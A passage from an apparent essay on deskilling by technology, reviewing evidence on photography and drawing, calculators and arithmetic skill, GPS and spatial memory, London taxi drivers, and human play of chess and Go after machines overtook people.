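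The teaching of drawing changed in the same period, so it is hard to separate out photography's effect. Bermingham discusses the two together. In Britain, Henry Cole and other reformers promoted schools of design so that British products could compete with French ones. They argued over whether students should start from the nude, as in France, or from geometry and copied ornament, as in Germany. French teaching was changing too. *The Rouillet Process and Drawing Education in Mid-Nineteenth-Century France* describes a reformer, Dupuis, who started beginners on simple solid shapes and opposed an inherited belief that only the gifted could learn to draw.

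Reforms like these aimed to teach drawing to more people, so they probably did not cause any fall in the number who drew. They could well explain why the drawing people learned shifted from landscapes and flowers towards ornament and technical accuracy. Photography better explains why amateur sketches of churches or relatives lost their use. However, the evidence for this explanation is what writers such as Talbot and John Ruskin thought photography was, rather than any count of people who stopped sketching.

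Drawing had already lost some of its prestige before photography, because people looked down on it as a lady's accomplishment. According to Kriz, Bermingham shows male artists and critics at the start of the century resisting what they saw as the feminisation of art.

Amateurs kept learning to draw. *Learning to Draw from Forgotten Manuals*, in Interalia Magazine, describes a personal collection of more than a hundred how-to-draw books from the 1900s to the 1980s, so publishers still expected to sell such books long after most families could get a camera.

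### From the Kodak to the phone camera

Few people could take up early amateur photography. With collodion, the photographer had to coat the plate, take the picture and develop it before the chemicals dried. Landscape photographers therefore had to bring a darkroom with them, and the whole kit weighed up to 120 pounds, according to Gernsheim. The amateurs were mostly surgeons, lawyers, writers and other people with money and time.

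George Eastman's Kodak of 1888 came loaded with film for about 100 pictures. Owners posted the whole camera back to the factory, which developed the film, made the prints and reloaded the camera. Eastman's slogan was "You press the button, we do the rest", and amateur photography became a craze within a few years. The table lists the tasks that this camera and its successors left to the photographer.

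| Equipment | Work the photographer no longer had to do | Work that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Wet plates, from 1851 | Drawing the likeness | Chemistry, exposure, focus, choice of subject, composition |
| Kodak, 1888 | Chemistry; the camera also had no settings for exposure or focus | Finding enough light and a suitable distance, choice of subject, composition |
| Automatic film cameras, twentieth century | Measuring light and, later, focusing | Choice of subject, composition, timing, selecting the best prints |
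| Phone cameras | Handling film and rationing shots; often correcting colour and contrast too | Choice of subject, composition, selecting from many more pictures |

The Kodak removed the need to set exposure and focus by restricting what its owner could photograph. Later cameras measured the light and the distance, so an unskilled person could get a sharp picture in much worse conditions. Gernsheim wrote in 1962 that even a fully automatic camera couldn't distinguish a meaningless snapshot from a significant picture. Many phones now do a little of this by suggesting the best frame from a burst. But someone still has to be there and point the phone at something, which an AI image generator doesn't require.

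Gernsheim believed that the old difficulties had made the pictures better. Photographers who could take only a few plates in a day worked out each picture before unpacking, while those with a roll of 36 exposures were tempted to shoot at random. He may be right, but he also says that only the keenest and most capable photographers put up with the wet-plate process. Average quality could therefore have fallen when photography became easier and more people took it up, even if nobody became less careful, so the decline is not enough to show deskilling. If 10,000 beginners joined 100 skilled photographers (invented numbers), the average picture would get much worse, although none of the 100 had lost any ability and the beginners had gained a little.

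Some amateurs responded to the Kodak by making photography difficult again. From the mid-1880s until the First World War, the pictorialists, who wanted photography recognised as an art, formed clubs across Europe, America and Japan. Many of them mixed their own pigments and worked on their prints by hand, and people sometimes mistook the results for drawings. Like the fiddler in the first section, they still had reasons to practise when pictures became cheaper. Pictorialism faded after 1920 as photographers came to prefer sharp, unaltered images.

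Participation since phones gained cameras is easier to establish than skill. The National Endowment for the Arts' *Who Is Personally Creating or Performing Art?* reports that about 11% of American adults made visual art such as paintings, sculpture or graphic design in 2022, while 13% took photographs as an art. These figures don't measure whether the photographers could set exposure by hand or the painters could catch a likeness.

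In Marseille in the 1850s, the number of people making portraits for a living rose about tenfold in a few years, while the number who could paint a miniature was falling towards zero. The same kind of count would have made portraiture there look healthy despite the loss of this skill.

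## Calculators and arithmetic without them

Arithmetic has left better records than portrait painting or playing music at home, because schools teach it and test it. It is also a narrower case, since a calculator does only the computation and leaves the user to choose the right calculation and judge whether the answer makes sense. A Japanese company announced the first production of pocket calculators in 1970. Foxman and Duffin's review of calculators in schools, *Who is being sensible about calculators?*, reports that they were common in homes and workplaces by the end of that decade. Most schools went on teaching children to do sums on paper.

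### Classroom trials

From the 1970s, researchers compared pupils who used calculators in lessons with pupils who did not. Two large reviews combined these trials by meta-analysis, which puts the results of many studies on a common scale and averages them. On this scale, a study's result is usually the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread.

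Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, combined 529 such effects from 79 reports covering all the school years. A 1986 article by Hembree and Donald Dessart made the results widely known. When calculators accompanied ordinary teaching, the average pupil got better at paper-and-pencil work, in plain exercises and problem solving. The exception was Grade 4, at about age nine or ten, where sustained calculator use seemed to harm basic skills. Perhaps children of that age are still learning the written methods and get too little practice when they use calculators, but one bad result among so many grades could also be chance.

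Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, updated this work with 307 effects from 53 later studies, and published a version in 2003. When tests allowed calculators, pupils of every age and ability did better. When tests didn't allow them, low-ability pupils and average high school students still improved at paper-and-pencil work, while calculators neither helped nor harmed the rest. Only the tests without calculators measure unaided performance. The same distinction applies to the school mathematics trial of a chatbot in a later section.

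These results are reassuring about adding a calculator to ordinary lessons, but they don't show what happens over decades of everyday use. The pupils in the trials were still learning and practising written arithmetic, so the calculator replaced only part of their practice. There was also little follow-up. Ellington had too little data for a clear result on whether pupils retained their skills, and could not analyse whether they could apply them to new material. Many children in the comparison groups presumably had a calculator at home. No trial of this kind can measure the effect of a whole school system giving less time to written arithmetic.

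A project in some English primary schools came closer to testing that decision. From 1986, children could use calculators from the age of six, and their teachers did not teach the standard written methods. Duffin, who evaluated the project, reported that the children's mental arithmetic developed alongside their calculator use, and that many of them met decimals and negative numbers much earlier than usual. An Australian project that began in 1990 had very similar results and, unlike the English one, included comparison groups. But both projects took place in a limited number of schools that had agreed to take part and got extra support, and Foxman and Duffin warn against expecting the same results from other schools without that support.

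### Dutch schools since 1987

The Netherlands has some of the best long-run evidence, because its national assessments have tested the same kinds of arithmetic since 1987. The table gives results for twelve-year-olds from Hickendorff (2011), *Explanatory latent variable modeling of mathematical ability in primary school*, with changes in standard deviations. The last column shows how many pupils reached the level that panels of teachers and other experts said 70–75% should reach.

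| Skill | Change, 1987 to 2004 | Reached the level in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-digit multiplication and division, paper allowed | −1.16 | 12% |
| Multi-digit addition and subtraction, paper allowed | −0.53 | 27% |
| Mental multiplication and division | −0.11 | 66% |
| Mental addition and subtraction | +0.53 | 50% |
| Estimation | +1.04 | 42% |
| Using a calculator (from a later starting year) | +0.26 | 34% |

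If scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 1.16 means that the average pupil of 2004 would have ranked about 12th from the bottom among 100 pupils of 1987. In estimation, the average pupil of 2004 would have ranked about 15th from the top. Both changes are very large for 17 years.

To find out what had happened to division, Hickendorff and colleagues went back to the test booklets from 1997 and 2004 and classified the pupils' working. To divide 432 by 12 with traditional long division, a pupil works through the digits, finding that 12 goes into 43 three times with 7 left over, then into 72 six times, which gives 36. Dutch textbooks had largely replaced this with repeated subtraction, in which the pupil takes away convenient multiples of 12, such as 20 twelves, then 10, then 6, and adds up the number of twelves.

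Fewer pupils used long division in 2004, and most of those who gave it up wrote down an answer with no working instead of taking up repeated subtraction. Answering without working was the least accurate approach, so the switch explains part of the decline. It can't explain all of it, because pupils also made more mistakes than before with each of the three main approaches.

These pupils were doing more of their arithmetic in their heads than before, not on a machine, and getting it wrong. Many could do better on paper, and in earlier experiments weaker pupils' scores rose when researchers required them to write down their calculations. In *Training Can Increase Students’ Choices for Written Solution Strategies*, Fagginger Auer, Hickendorff and van Putten (2018) then tried to get pupils to choose written working more often. They gave 147 below-average twelve-year-olds three individual training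 sessions of 15 minutes. One group had to write out their working and got a step-by-step plan when they made a mistake, while the other group just practised and heard whether each answer was right. Both groups wrote down more and scored considerably higher afterwards, by similar amounts. There was no untrained group, so ordinary lessons may account for some of the gain. Still, such fast improvement suggests that the pupils had probably neglected the skill rather than lost it.

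The division results also shouldn't be taken to represent Dutch arithmetic as a whole. Universiteit Leiden's *Debunking myths concerning teaching arithmetic* describes overall performance as fairly constant over 30 years. *Factsheet basisvaardigheden rekenen en wiskunde* (2025), from the Dutch curriculum institute SLO, reports that average arithmetic skill has not changed since 2019, although only 45.6% of pupils in ordinary primary schools reach the target level, short of the 65% goal.

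### Comparing generations

Canadian university students seem to have become slower and less accurate at simple arithmetic. LeFevre, Douglas and Wylie (2017), in *Declines in Numeracy Skill among University Students*, compared students aged 18 to 24 on problems such as 34 + 17 and 127 × 9. Fluency, which combines speed and accuracy, was about half as high in 2010 as in the early 1990s. The size of the decline is uncertain, since the article elsewhere puts it at 25–40% over 20 years.

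Students in Northern Ireland averaged 53% on a broader mathematics test in 1992 and 41% in 2002. A group of psychology students scored 46% in 2013, so there may have been some recovery. However, LeFevre and colleagues say performance on the calculation questions declined markedly over three decades. All these comparisons use university students, so the averages may have fallen partly because universities admitted a wider range of people.

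*Computational and reasoning abilities in arithmetic* (Geary, Hamson and colleagues, 1997) covered a much longer period by comparing school pupils with people aged 60 to 80 in the United States and China. One test allowed four minutes for additions such as 19 + 8 + 27. The older Americans got 39 right on average, and American pupils in their last year of school got 36, even though the researchers had picked pupils taking advanced mathematics courses. In China, by contrast, the young averaged about 47 and the old about 27.

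Older Americans might owe their good scores to decades of adding up bills, not to better schooling. The Chinese results count against this, because older Chinese people also had a lifetime to practise. But Chinese schooling may have improved enough to hide any benefit of the extra years of practice. An earlier study, *Are East Asian Versus American Differences in Arithmetical Ability a Recent Phenomenon?* (Geary, Salthouse and colleagues, 1996), helps a little. American students easily beat older Americans on tests of perceptual speed and spatial ability but only matched them in arithmetic. The paper also cites observations from the 1930s that American children typically knew the basic addition and subtraction facts by the end of third grade. Later research suggested that only about half of North American college students knew all of them.

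### Calculators or the curriculum

As with portrait miniatures, the American decline began before the machine arrived, so calculators can't be its only cause. Geary and colleagues cite work by the psychologist K. Warner Schaie, who found that people who started school in the 1920s and 1930s were better at sums than those who started just after the Second World War. The second group was better than people who started in the mid-1960s or later. Nobody in the first two groups could have learned arithmetic with a pocket calculator.

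Later American results fit changes in teaching better than the spread of calculators. According to ASCD's *The Arithmetic Gap*, the share of 17-year-olds who answered fraction questions correctly rose from 67% in 1982 to 76% in 1990, when calculators were already widespread, and then fell to 56% in 1999. In 1989 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics recommended less emphasis on written computation, and by 2000 all but two states had modelled their standards on its advice (Brookings, 2016). The timing is suggestive, but Brookings' *Trends in Math Achievement* cautions that such figures rest on a small number of test questions.

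The Dutch pattern also looks more like an effect of the curriculum than of calculators. The reformed curriculum was designed to help pupils understand numbers and find their own methods, and it reduced the time for standard written procedures. Pupils got worse at those procedures but much better at mental addition and estimation, which schools emphasised. If they had relied on calculators for everything, their mental addition and estimation would presumably have got worse too.

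However, the assessments showed no relation between the Dutch decline and the introduction of new textbooks, according to a thesis summary from IOPS, a graduate school in psychometrics. This objection is weaker than it sounds because more than 90% of schools already used reform textbooks by 1997, which left few traditional classes for comparison.

The strongest case for blaming calculators comes from Canada. LeFevre and colleagues found that fluency was related to the age at which students said they had first used a calculator. They also blame curriculum changes in the late 1990s, which gave teachers many more topics to cover. But those changes can't explain all of the 20% drop that Carleton University's *Math Fluency Practice* (2014) reports between students educated in the 1980s and those educated in the 1990s, because many of the second group must have learned their tables before the reforms.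 Calculators could have contributed, but the relation with age of first use doesn't prove it, because children who found arithmetic hard may have got calculators earlier.

Comparisons between countries don't establish whether calculators weaken arithmetic without them. In 1991, Korea and Switzerland kept calculators out of classrooms until late and scored well, while England and the United States allowed them and scored badly in number work. But France and the Soviet Union also allowed them and scored well. England's number scores had already been low in 1981, before calculators were generally available in its schools. Permission often made little difference, because many primary teachers hardly used calculators even when they were allowed to.

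The two explanations overlap. Foxman and Duffin describe how Girling and Plunkett, in separate influential English papers from the late 1970s, argued that the calculator had removed the reason for teaching standard written methods. Where reformers accepted that argument, calculators reduced practice even for children who seldom used one. As with the cinema orchestras, someone other than the person practising made the decision to reduce practice. But Dutch reformers also had educational reasons, so it is unclear how much of their reform to attribute to calculators.

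Changes in teaching are a better-supported explanation than everyday calculator use for the Dutch and American declines, and the Canadian decline probably has both causes. No population got calculators while keeping its old curriculum, so nobody can estimate the effect of everyday use separately.

### A calculator that gave wrong answers

The decline, whatever its cause, matters for oversight only if people with weaker arithmetic miss more of a machine's errors. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave university students in Louisiana and Texas an on-screen calculator programmed to give wrong answers to certain problems, and tested how well they caught the errors. The researchers told the students they were helping to test a tutoring program. A student counted as suspicious on a problem if they retyped the sum, or ignored the calculator and entered the correct answer.

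In the first experiment, half of the 240 students had a faulty calculator that added 15% to two answers, and hardly anyone noticed. The researchers then tried errors of 30%, 60%, 90% and 120% on small groups, and only the 120% errors made many more people suspicious. They used 120% errors in two further experiments, with 120 and 122 students, and added two errors that broke a basic rule of arithmetic. In the last experiment, the best performers could win a gift card.

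| Problem | Correct answer | Calculator's answer | Suspicious users | With a prize on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 60 | 21% | not tested |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 7% | not tested |
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 114 | 61% | 55% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 15% | 30% |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 58% | 39% |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26% | 38% |

(For the two 120% errors with a prize, the paper's percentages do not match its own counts. The table uses the counts.)

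Whether people noticed an error depended on more than its size. More than half caught an answer that was 120% too high when the problem was easy, but most missed an equally large error in a division problem. Half the students saw bare numbers, and half saw the same problems as stories, in which the subtraction gave a grandmother's age and the division gave the cost of a college credit hour. The stories made no difference when the error was 15% but helped a great deal when it was 120%, presumably because 114 was an implausible age in 1994 for somebody born in 1942. In a comparison of the experiments, the larger error did not significantly increase suspicion among students who saw only bare numbers.

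In all three experiments, students with higher numeracy scores were more likely to notice errors. They used the calculator as much as other students, so their advantage was in checking its answers. The prize made students more accurate on the mathematics questions overall but did not make them significantly more suspicious. A four-second delay before each answer, meant to give them time to estimate, did not help either. Students who had caught one error kept using the calculator as often as before.

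This is good evidence of automation bias. Trusting a calculator is reasonable in ordinary life, since a working one almost never gets a sum wrong. But if its user presses the wrong key or chooses the wrong operation, the result will look just as authoritative. The experiments don't show that growing up with calculators made the students careless, because they had no comparison group that grew up without calculators. They also didn't test whether training people in arithmetic improved error detection.

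### Does losing long division matter?

People who favor dropping long division can point out that hardly anyone needs it. Plunkett cited research from 1975 in which 11-year-olds did over half of their calculations by non-standard methods, although schools then taught the standard ones. Lessons on long division also take time from other topics. The Dutch results show that estimation can improve greatly while written division gets much worse, so estimation does not depend on written division in any simple way.

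Defenders of written arithmetic, including many professional mathematicians, argue that its procedures prepare pupils for later mathematics. LeFevre and colleagues plausibly suggest that someone who has to work out 7 × 8 in the middle of an algebra problem has less attention left for the algebra. In a sample of 236 undergraduates, *The Hierarchical Relations Among Mathematical Competencies* found that skill in multiplication and division predicted skill with fractions, which in turn predicted skill in algebra. This is a correlation, and people who are good at one kind of mathematics tend to be good at others. The finding also concerns multiplication and division in general, so it supports knowing one's tables more than learning a particular method of dividing on paper.

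Estimation may not be an easy skill to fall back on, either. *Arithmetic Proficiency Across Adulthood* tested 134 adults aged 20 to 68 and found approximate calculation the hardest of its tasks. People who did well on one calculation task tended to do well on the others, and those who dealt with numbers more often scored higher, whatever their age. Even after the large Dutch improvement, only 42% of pupils reached the expected level in estimation. Earlier research cited by LaCour and colleagues found that students almost never estimate an answer before calculating it, so knowing how to estimate doesn't protect people who don't do it.

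A calculator does not help people understand the problem they need to solve. *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students*, a review, describes three small studies of calculator use in tests on drug doses. One linked calculators to fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones, which presumably include setting up the wrong sum. Another found a slight overall benefit but no help with conceptual problems, and the third found no significant differences.

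On this evidence, people probably don't need long division to check a calculator, but they do need to know their multiplication tables and have a habit of estimating. A student who knows that 12 × 6 is 72 can see that 12 × 600 is 7,200, so 6,766 ÷ 12 must be a little under 600. The student can then reject both of the rigged calculator's answers, including the 648 that 93% of users accepted. In Canada, the current argument is about the tables. CTV News' *Why Canadian students are falling behind in math* describes a recent C.D. Howe Institute report that calls for a compulsory multiplication check by the end of Grade 4.

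## Satellite navigation and finding one's way

Schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived, but most people never had a lesson in finding their way around a town. They learned by going places, which included getting lost and working out how to get back. Satellite navigation, usually called GPS, removes much of that practice without anyone deciding to give it up, because drivers turn it on just to arrive on time.

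People also want the most guidance in unfamiliar places, where they have the most to learn. *Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility* (2026) surveyed 222 Americans who used navigation apps on foot. Of these, 53% also used one always or often when driving. In unfamiliar areas, 70% preferred turn-by-turn instructions to a map of the whole route, while 76% preferred the map in familiar areas.

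### Following turns and knowing the layout

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) distinguishes two ways of navigating without a device. People can learn a sequence of actions, such as "left at the bakery, then right at the next corner", or they can form a mental map by learning where landmarks lie in relation to each other. Learning a sequence depends on the caudate nucleus, a part of the brain that also handles habits such as riding a bicycle, while forming a mental map depends on the hippocampus, which also supports memory for events.

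A sequence of turns is enough for a daily commute, and people can follow a familiar one with little thought. The sequence fails when roadworks close one of the streets or the journey starts somewhere else. Someone with a mental map can find another route, and may notice when the satnav is directing them away from their destination.

With turn-by-turn guidance, people can follow an instruction at each corner without knowing where they are or which way they are heading. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* (2026) notes that people reading a printed map had to keep checking it against their surroundings, which arrows and voice commands make unnecessary. Dahmani and Bohbot cite a brain-scanning study in which the hippocampus was less active when people navigating a film simulation received instructions at each turn than when they chose the way themselves.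 This shows a difference in brain activity during the journey, but not that guidance causes lasting harm.

Knowing the terrain can be very important for judging GPS directions. Dahmani and Bohbot give the example of the Inuit, who traditionally find their way by the wind, snowdrift patterns and the stars. In parts of northern Canada, the direct route shown by GPS is rarely the best one, because it does not take safety into account. A traveller who relies too heavily on the device can die if it breaks down.

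### What people remember of a guided route

In a 2008 experiment, Ishikawa and colleagues had three groups of people walk six routes. One group used GPS, another used paper maps, and the third had no aid but had already walked each route once with an experimenter. At the end of each route, the walkers estimated the direction of the starting point and drew the route. The GPS group did worse at both tasks than the group with no aid. They also stopped more often and walked further than either other group.

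Part of this result may be out of date. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, the researchers' explanations were that people were unfamiliar with the device, that its small screen couldn't always show both the walker and the destination, and that it encouraged them to look down. Only the last clearly applies to phones today. The comparison also favoured the group with no aid, because they were walking each route for the second time.

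*Smartphones and Cognition* (2017) describes an early driving experiment by Burnett and Lee that has a similar problem. Half the drivers studied a map of a virtual neighbourhood for as long as they liked and then drove from memory. The other half saw the map for only 20 seconds and then followed voice instructions. The guided drivers learned less about the area, but some of the difference could come from their limited time with the map.

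Later experiments gave mixed results. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six that compared what GPS users and other people learned about an area. The GPS users did worse in two, better in two and about the same in two. The two favourable results are weak, because one study let people use the device during the test, and in the other the GPS users drew more paths on their maps but no more landmarks. Münzer and colleagues (2012) found that people with turn-by-turn guidance made fewer mistakes on the way than people with a map or compass display, but learned less about the layout.

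The review also included a meta-analysis of 81 effects from 18 studies, some of them experiments and others surveys of people's habits.

| What the studies measured | Correlation with GPS use | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the environment | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Wayfinding | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

These relations are small. GPS use is associated with about 3% of the variation in people's knowledge of an environment. Eight of the nine wayfinding experiments in the review tested people while they were using the device, so the wayfinding result does not measure unaided performance. Miola and colleagues judged that 69% of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias.

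People can remember much of a short walk even when they follow turn-by-turn guidance. *Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility* reports a field experiment in which 195 students in Melbourne walked routes of about 1.5 kilometres, some with turn-by-turn guidance and others with only a map showing the route. When they sketched the route straight afterwards, the students with turn-by-turn guidance got 86% of the turns right and those with the map got 87%. The study was big enough to detect only a large difference, and nearly a third of the students said they already knew the route. People can also remember the turns without having a mental map of the area.

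### The Montreal drivers

Forgetting a guided route is a small loss if people can still learn a new area when they need to. Dahmani and Bohbot tested whether regular GPS use weakens that ability. They recruited 50 people in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, who drove at least four days a week, and used detailed questions to estimate each person's lifetime hours of GPS use.

The drivers then explored two virtual mazes without guidance. In one, a dozen paths led out from a central platform, with pyramids, mountains and a pond in the background. The drivers saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair had an object at the end. The researchers then rearranged the pairs. A driver who had learned "when I see the pyramids, go left" would often go wrong, while one who had learned where the right path lay in relation to the pyramids could still find it. After exploring the other maze, the drivers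 drew a map of it and scored points for including landmarks and placing them correctly.

Drivers with more GPS experience did somewhat worse on several measures. The correlation between lifetime GPS hours and map drawing was −0.22. The paper's interval of −0.41 to −0.02 excludes zero, but it is one-tailed because the researchers had predicted the direction of the effect. By the standard formula, a two-sided 95% interval for 50 people would be about −0.47 to 0.06, so the data are also compatible with no relation.

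About three years later, the researchers invited everyone back, which they had not planned at the start. Many of the participants had been students who had since moved away, and only 13 returned. Those who had used GPS for more hours since the first test declined more steeply in map drawing (correlation −0.52) and in the second of the trials with rearranged paths (−0.68). In the first of those trials, however, the correlation was 0.05.

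Thirteen people are too few for reliable figures, since one or two unusual drivers can change a correlation greatly. For the map-drawing result, the standard formula gives a range from about −0.85 to 0.12, much wider than the paper's own interval. Seven of the follow-up's 22 correlations were statistically significant, which is more than chance would usually produce, but many of the measures overlap. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against strong conclusions.

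A bigger follow-up of the same kind would give more precise correlations but wouldn't establish the cause, because the drivers chose how much to use GPS. Someone who loses interest in exploring, for example, might both use GPS more and get less practice at learning new places. To separate the effect of GPS from such differences, researchers would have to assign people to navigate with or without it for a long time.

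Fajnerová and colleagues came closest to this in 2018. Their participants wore glasses that displayed GPS guidance for about three hours a week over three months. They became no worse at estimating directions or finding their way than people without the aid. This is evidence against a fast decline, but three months is short, and Miola and colleagues rate the study as having a high risk of bias.

### Do poor navigators use GPS more?

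The correlations could also arise because people who are bad at finding their way use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this, noting that lifetime GPS hours barely correlated with how drivers rated their own sense of direction (0.07). If people were using GPS to compensate for a weakness, those with the most hours should have rated themselves lower.

The argument depends on self-ratings reflecting ability fairly, but in this study they did not. They were unrelated to performance in the map-drawing maze. In the other maze, drivers who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse when the paths changed. So the self-ratings can't rule out that drivers who were already poor at learning layouts used GPS more. Drivers who felt dependent on GPS did rate their sense of direction much lower, with a correlation of −0.58.

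Other research makes reverse causation more likely. *How is GPS used?* (2024) reports that people who depend more on GPS tend to be more anxious about finding their way and less inclined to explore. Such people would probably get less practice even without a device. Miola and colleagues think that poor navigation leads people to use GPS more, which then makes them worse at navigating, though the studies they reviewed can't establish this.

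In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025), healthy older people who used GPS more frequently had less confidence in their sense of direction but did no worse on objective navigation tests. The authors suggest that GPS use may depend more on confidence than on ability. They also suggest that these drivers may have formed their skills before GPS became common in the 2000s. If so, the greater danger may be that people who grow up with guidance never learn to navigate (never-skilling), rather than that people who learned without it lose the skill (deskilling). This is only one possible explanation for the null result on the navigation tests.

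### London taxi drivers

London's taxi drivers provide the best evidence that practice builds this skill. To get a licence, they must learn roughly 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross station and thousands of places of interest. The training, called "the Knowledge", typically takes three to four years. In *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, Woollett and Maguire (2011) tested and scanned 79 male trainees at the start of their training and 31 men who were not training.

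At that point the trainees who later qualified did not differ from the other men in memory, intelligence or brain structure. Three to four years later, 39 qualified drivers and 20 trainees who had not qualified came back. The back part of the hippocampus had grown in every qualified driver, while the scans showed no significant change in the unqualified trainees or the untrained men. Both the qualified and unqualified trainees were now better than the untrained men at judging how London landmarks lay in relation to each other.

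This is much stronger evidence than the Montreal follow-up, because the groups were larger and started out alike, but nobody assigned the trainees to study more or less. Those who qualified trained for about 35 hours a week, compared with 17 for those who didn't, and Woollett and Maguire acknowledge that the successful trainees may have had a genetic advantage in adapting to the training. The result also comes from years of deliberate study, so it doesn't show how much practice an ordinary driver gets from a few unguided trips a week.

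The drivers' skill seems to carry over to other places. *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments* (2010) found that taxi drivers learned an unfamiliar town better than other people did, although they had more trouble adding a new district to what they already knew of London. The training also seems to impair some other kinds of memory. In the scanning study, newly qualified drivers were worse than the untrained men at redrawing a complicated figure from memory after half an hour. Woollett and Maguire (2009), in *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, had already found that experienced drivers were worse at forming and retaining new associations.

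Less is known about what happens when the practice stops. Woollett and Maguire cite research on retired taxi drivers that found the opposite pattern in the hippocampus and the memory tests, as if the effects of training had begun to reverse. They call this only a hint. The research compared retired drivers with other people rather than following the same drivers into retirement, and retired drivers are also older. A change in brain volume also doesn't show how well someone can still find their way across London.

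Licensing rules keep London's working cabbies practising navigation. According to CBS News' *Robotaxis are on the road to London* (2026), they still have to memorise the streets, even as several companies try to bring driverless taxis to the city. Other drivers have no such requirement, so they practise only when they happen to travel without guidance.

### Guidance that people learn from

People practised finding their way only as a by-product of getting somewhere, so one remedy is to design guidance that restores some of that practice. The device would then complement people's own navigation by helping them learn the area as well as reach their destination.

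Giving people more information about the overall layout to help them learn their surroundings has had mixed results. *Redesigning navigational aids using virtual global landmarks to improve spatial knowledge retrieval* (2022) describes a display that keeps distant landmarks, such as a mountain, visible even when buildings hide them, so that users always know which way they are facing. *Get the unbalance right* (2026), a paper on offloading, concludes that aids that promote a mental map seem able to help navigation while preserving spatial memory. But Yüksel, Boogaart and Weisberg (2025), in *This is not the way*, found that cues to overall direction did not improve learning in virtual reality. Ding, Chan and Saunders (2026), in *Does viewing a top-down map facilitate spatial learning from navigation*, found no overall gain in accuracy in two experiments where people saw a simple map before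 exploring.

Changing the spoken instructions worked better. In *Modified Navigation Instructions for Spatial Navigation Assistance Systems* (Gramann, Hoepner and Karrer-Gauss, 2017), 46 people followed a route with seven turns in a driving simulator. One group heard ordinary instructions to turn at the next intersection. Another heard instructions that named a landmark and its purpose, such as "Please turn right at the concert hall. Here you can attend concerts." A third heard instructions that mentioned something they liked, such as their favourite film at the cinema.

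All three groups then drove the route again without guidance. Those who had heard ordinary instructions made 4.94 errors on average, compared with 2.25 for those who had heard about landmarks and 1.54 for those whose instructions included personal details. The last two figures did not differ significantly. The new instructions did not significantly worsen the driving or make the guided drive more demanding. Drivers who had heard ordinary instructions were particularly bad at recognising the landmarks at the turns, perhaps because the voice had directed their attention to the intersection and away from the buildings around it.

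The session took less than an hour, so the experiment can't show whether people would remember the route a week later, or whether years of such guidance would make them better at learning new places. It also mainly tested whether they had learned the landmarks and turns. The researchers asked for sketch maps, but most were too poor to show whether anybody had learned the overall layout.

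## Chess and Go after machines became stronger than people

Many people still play chess and Go, although machines now play both far better than any human. This may be because people play these games for their own sake, whereas drivers use GPS to get somewhere. The two games are the main counterexample to the claim that a better machine stops people practising, but Go is weaker evidence because the number of players in Japan has halved since 2006.

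### When the machines overtook people

Machines are usually said to have overtaken people at chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match (*Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation*, 2025). The comparable win in Go came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the top professionals, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, according to Dean (2026) in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*. In 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie of China 3–0.

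A match in July 2026 gives some idea of the current gap between people and Go programs. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, faced the program KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favour. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that this put Shin 18.5 points ahead at the start of the deciding game, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. Shin also had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), had to stop calculating during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game badly and won the next two. Koreans celebrated with good reason, since KataGo had easily beaten other professionals at the same handicap, but the best player in the world had needed all of these advantages to win.

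### How many people still play

Japan has unusually useful figures because a government survey asks people whether they have played Go or shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, including on computers and online. The table uses the totals that Japan's main Go association, the Nihon Ki-in (日本棋院, 2025), published in a report on its finances.

| Year | Go players | Change over five years | Shogi players | Change over five years |
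|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2,046,000 | | 4,416,000 | |
| 2011 | 1,528,000 | −25% | 3,929,000 | −11% |
| 2016 | 1,401,000 | −8% | 3,633,000 | −8% |
| 2021 | 1,046,000 | −25% | 3,370,000 | −7% |

The decline in the last two rows is weak evidence that AlphaGo drove players away, because Go had lost players just as fast between 2006 and 2011, when no program could beat a top professional. The 2021 survey also took place during the pandemic, which kept people away from the clubs where they played face to face.

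Comparing Go with shogi doesn't settle what effect AlphaGo had. Go fell by 18 percentage points more than shogi between 2016 and 2021, but the gap was already 14 points in the first period and almost nothing in the second, so the two games were not on the parallel trends that a difference-in-differences estimate requires. Programs also overtook shogi's champions at around the same time, and shogi had a teenage star, Sota Fujii, whose winning streak made national news in 2017.

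According to the 日本棋院 report, the association has run deficits for most of the past 30 years, partly because payments to professionals have grown from 29% of its income in 1985 to more than half. Its marketing has mostly reached people who already play well, and the association now wants to attract others. Income from professional tournaments has held up fairly well, although the tournaments have become less profitable. Sponsors evidently still pay to see people play, ten years after a program became much stronger than the best players in the world.

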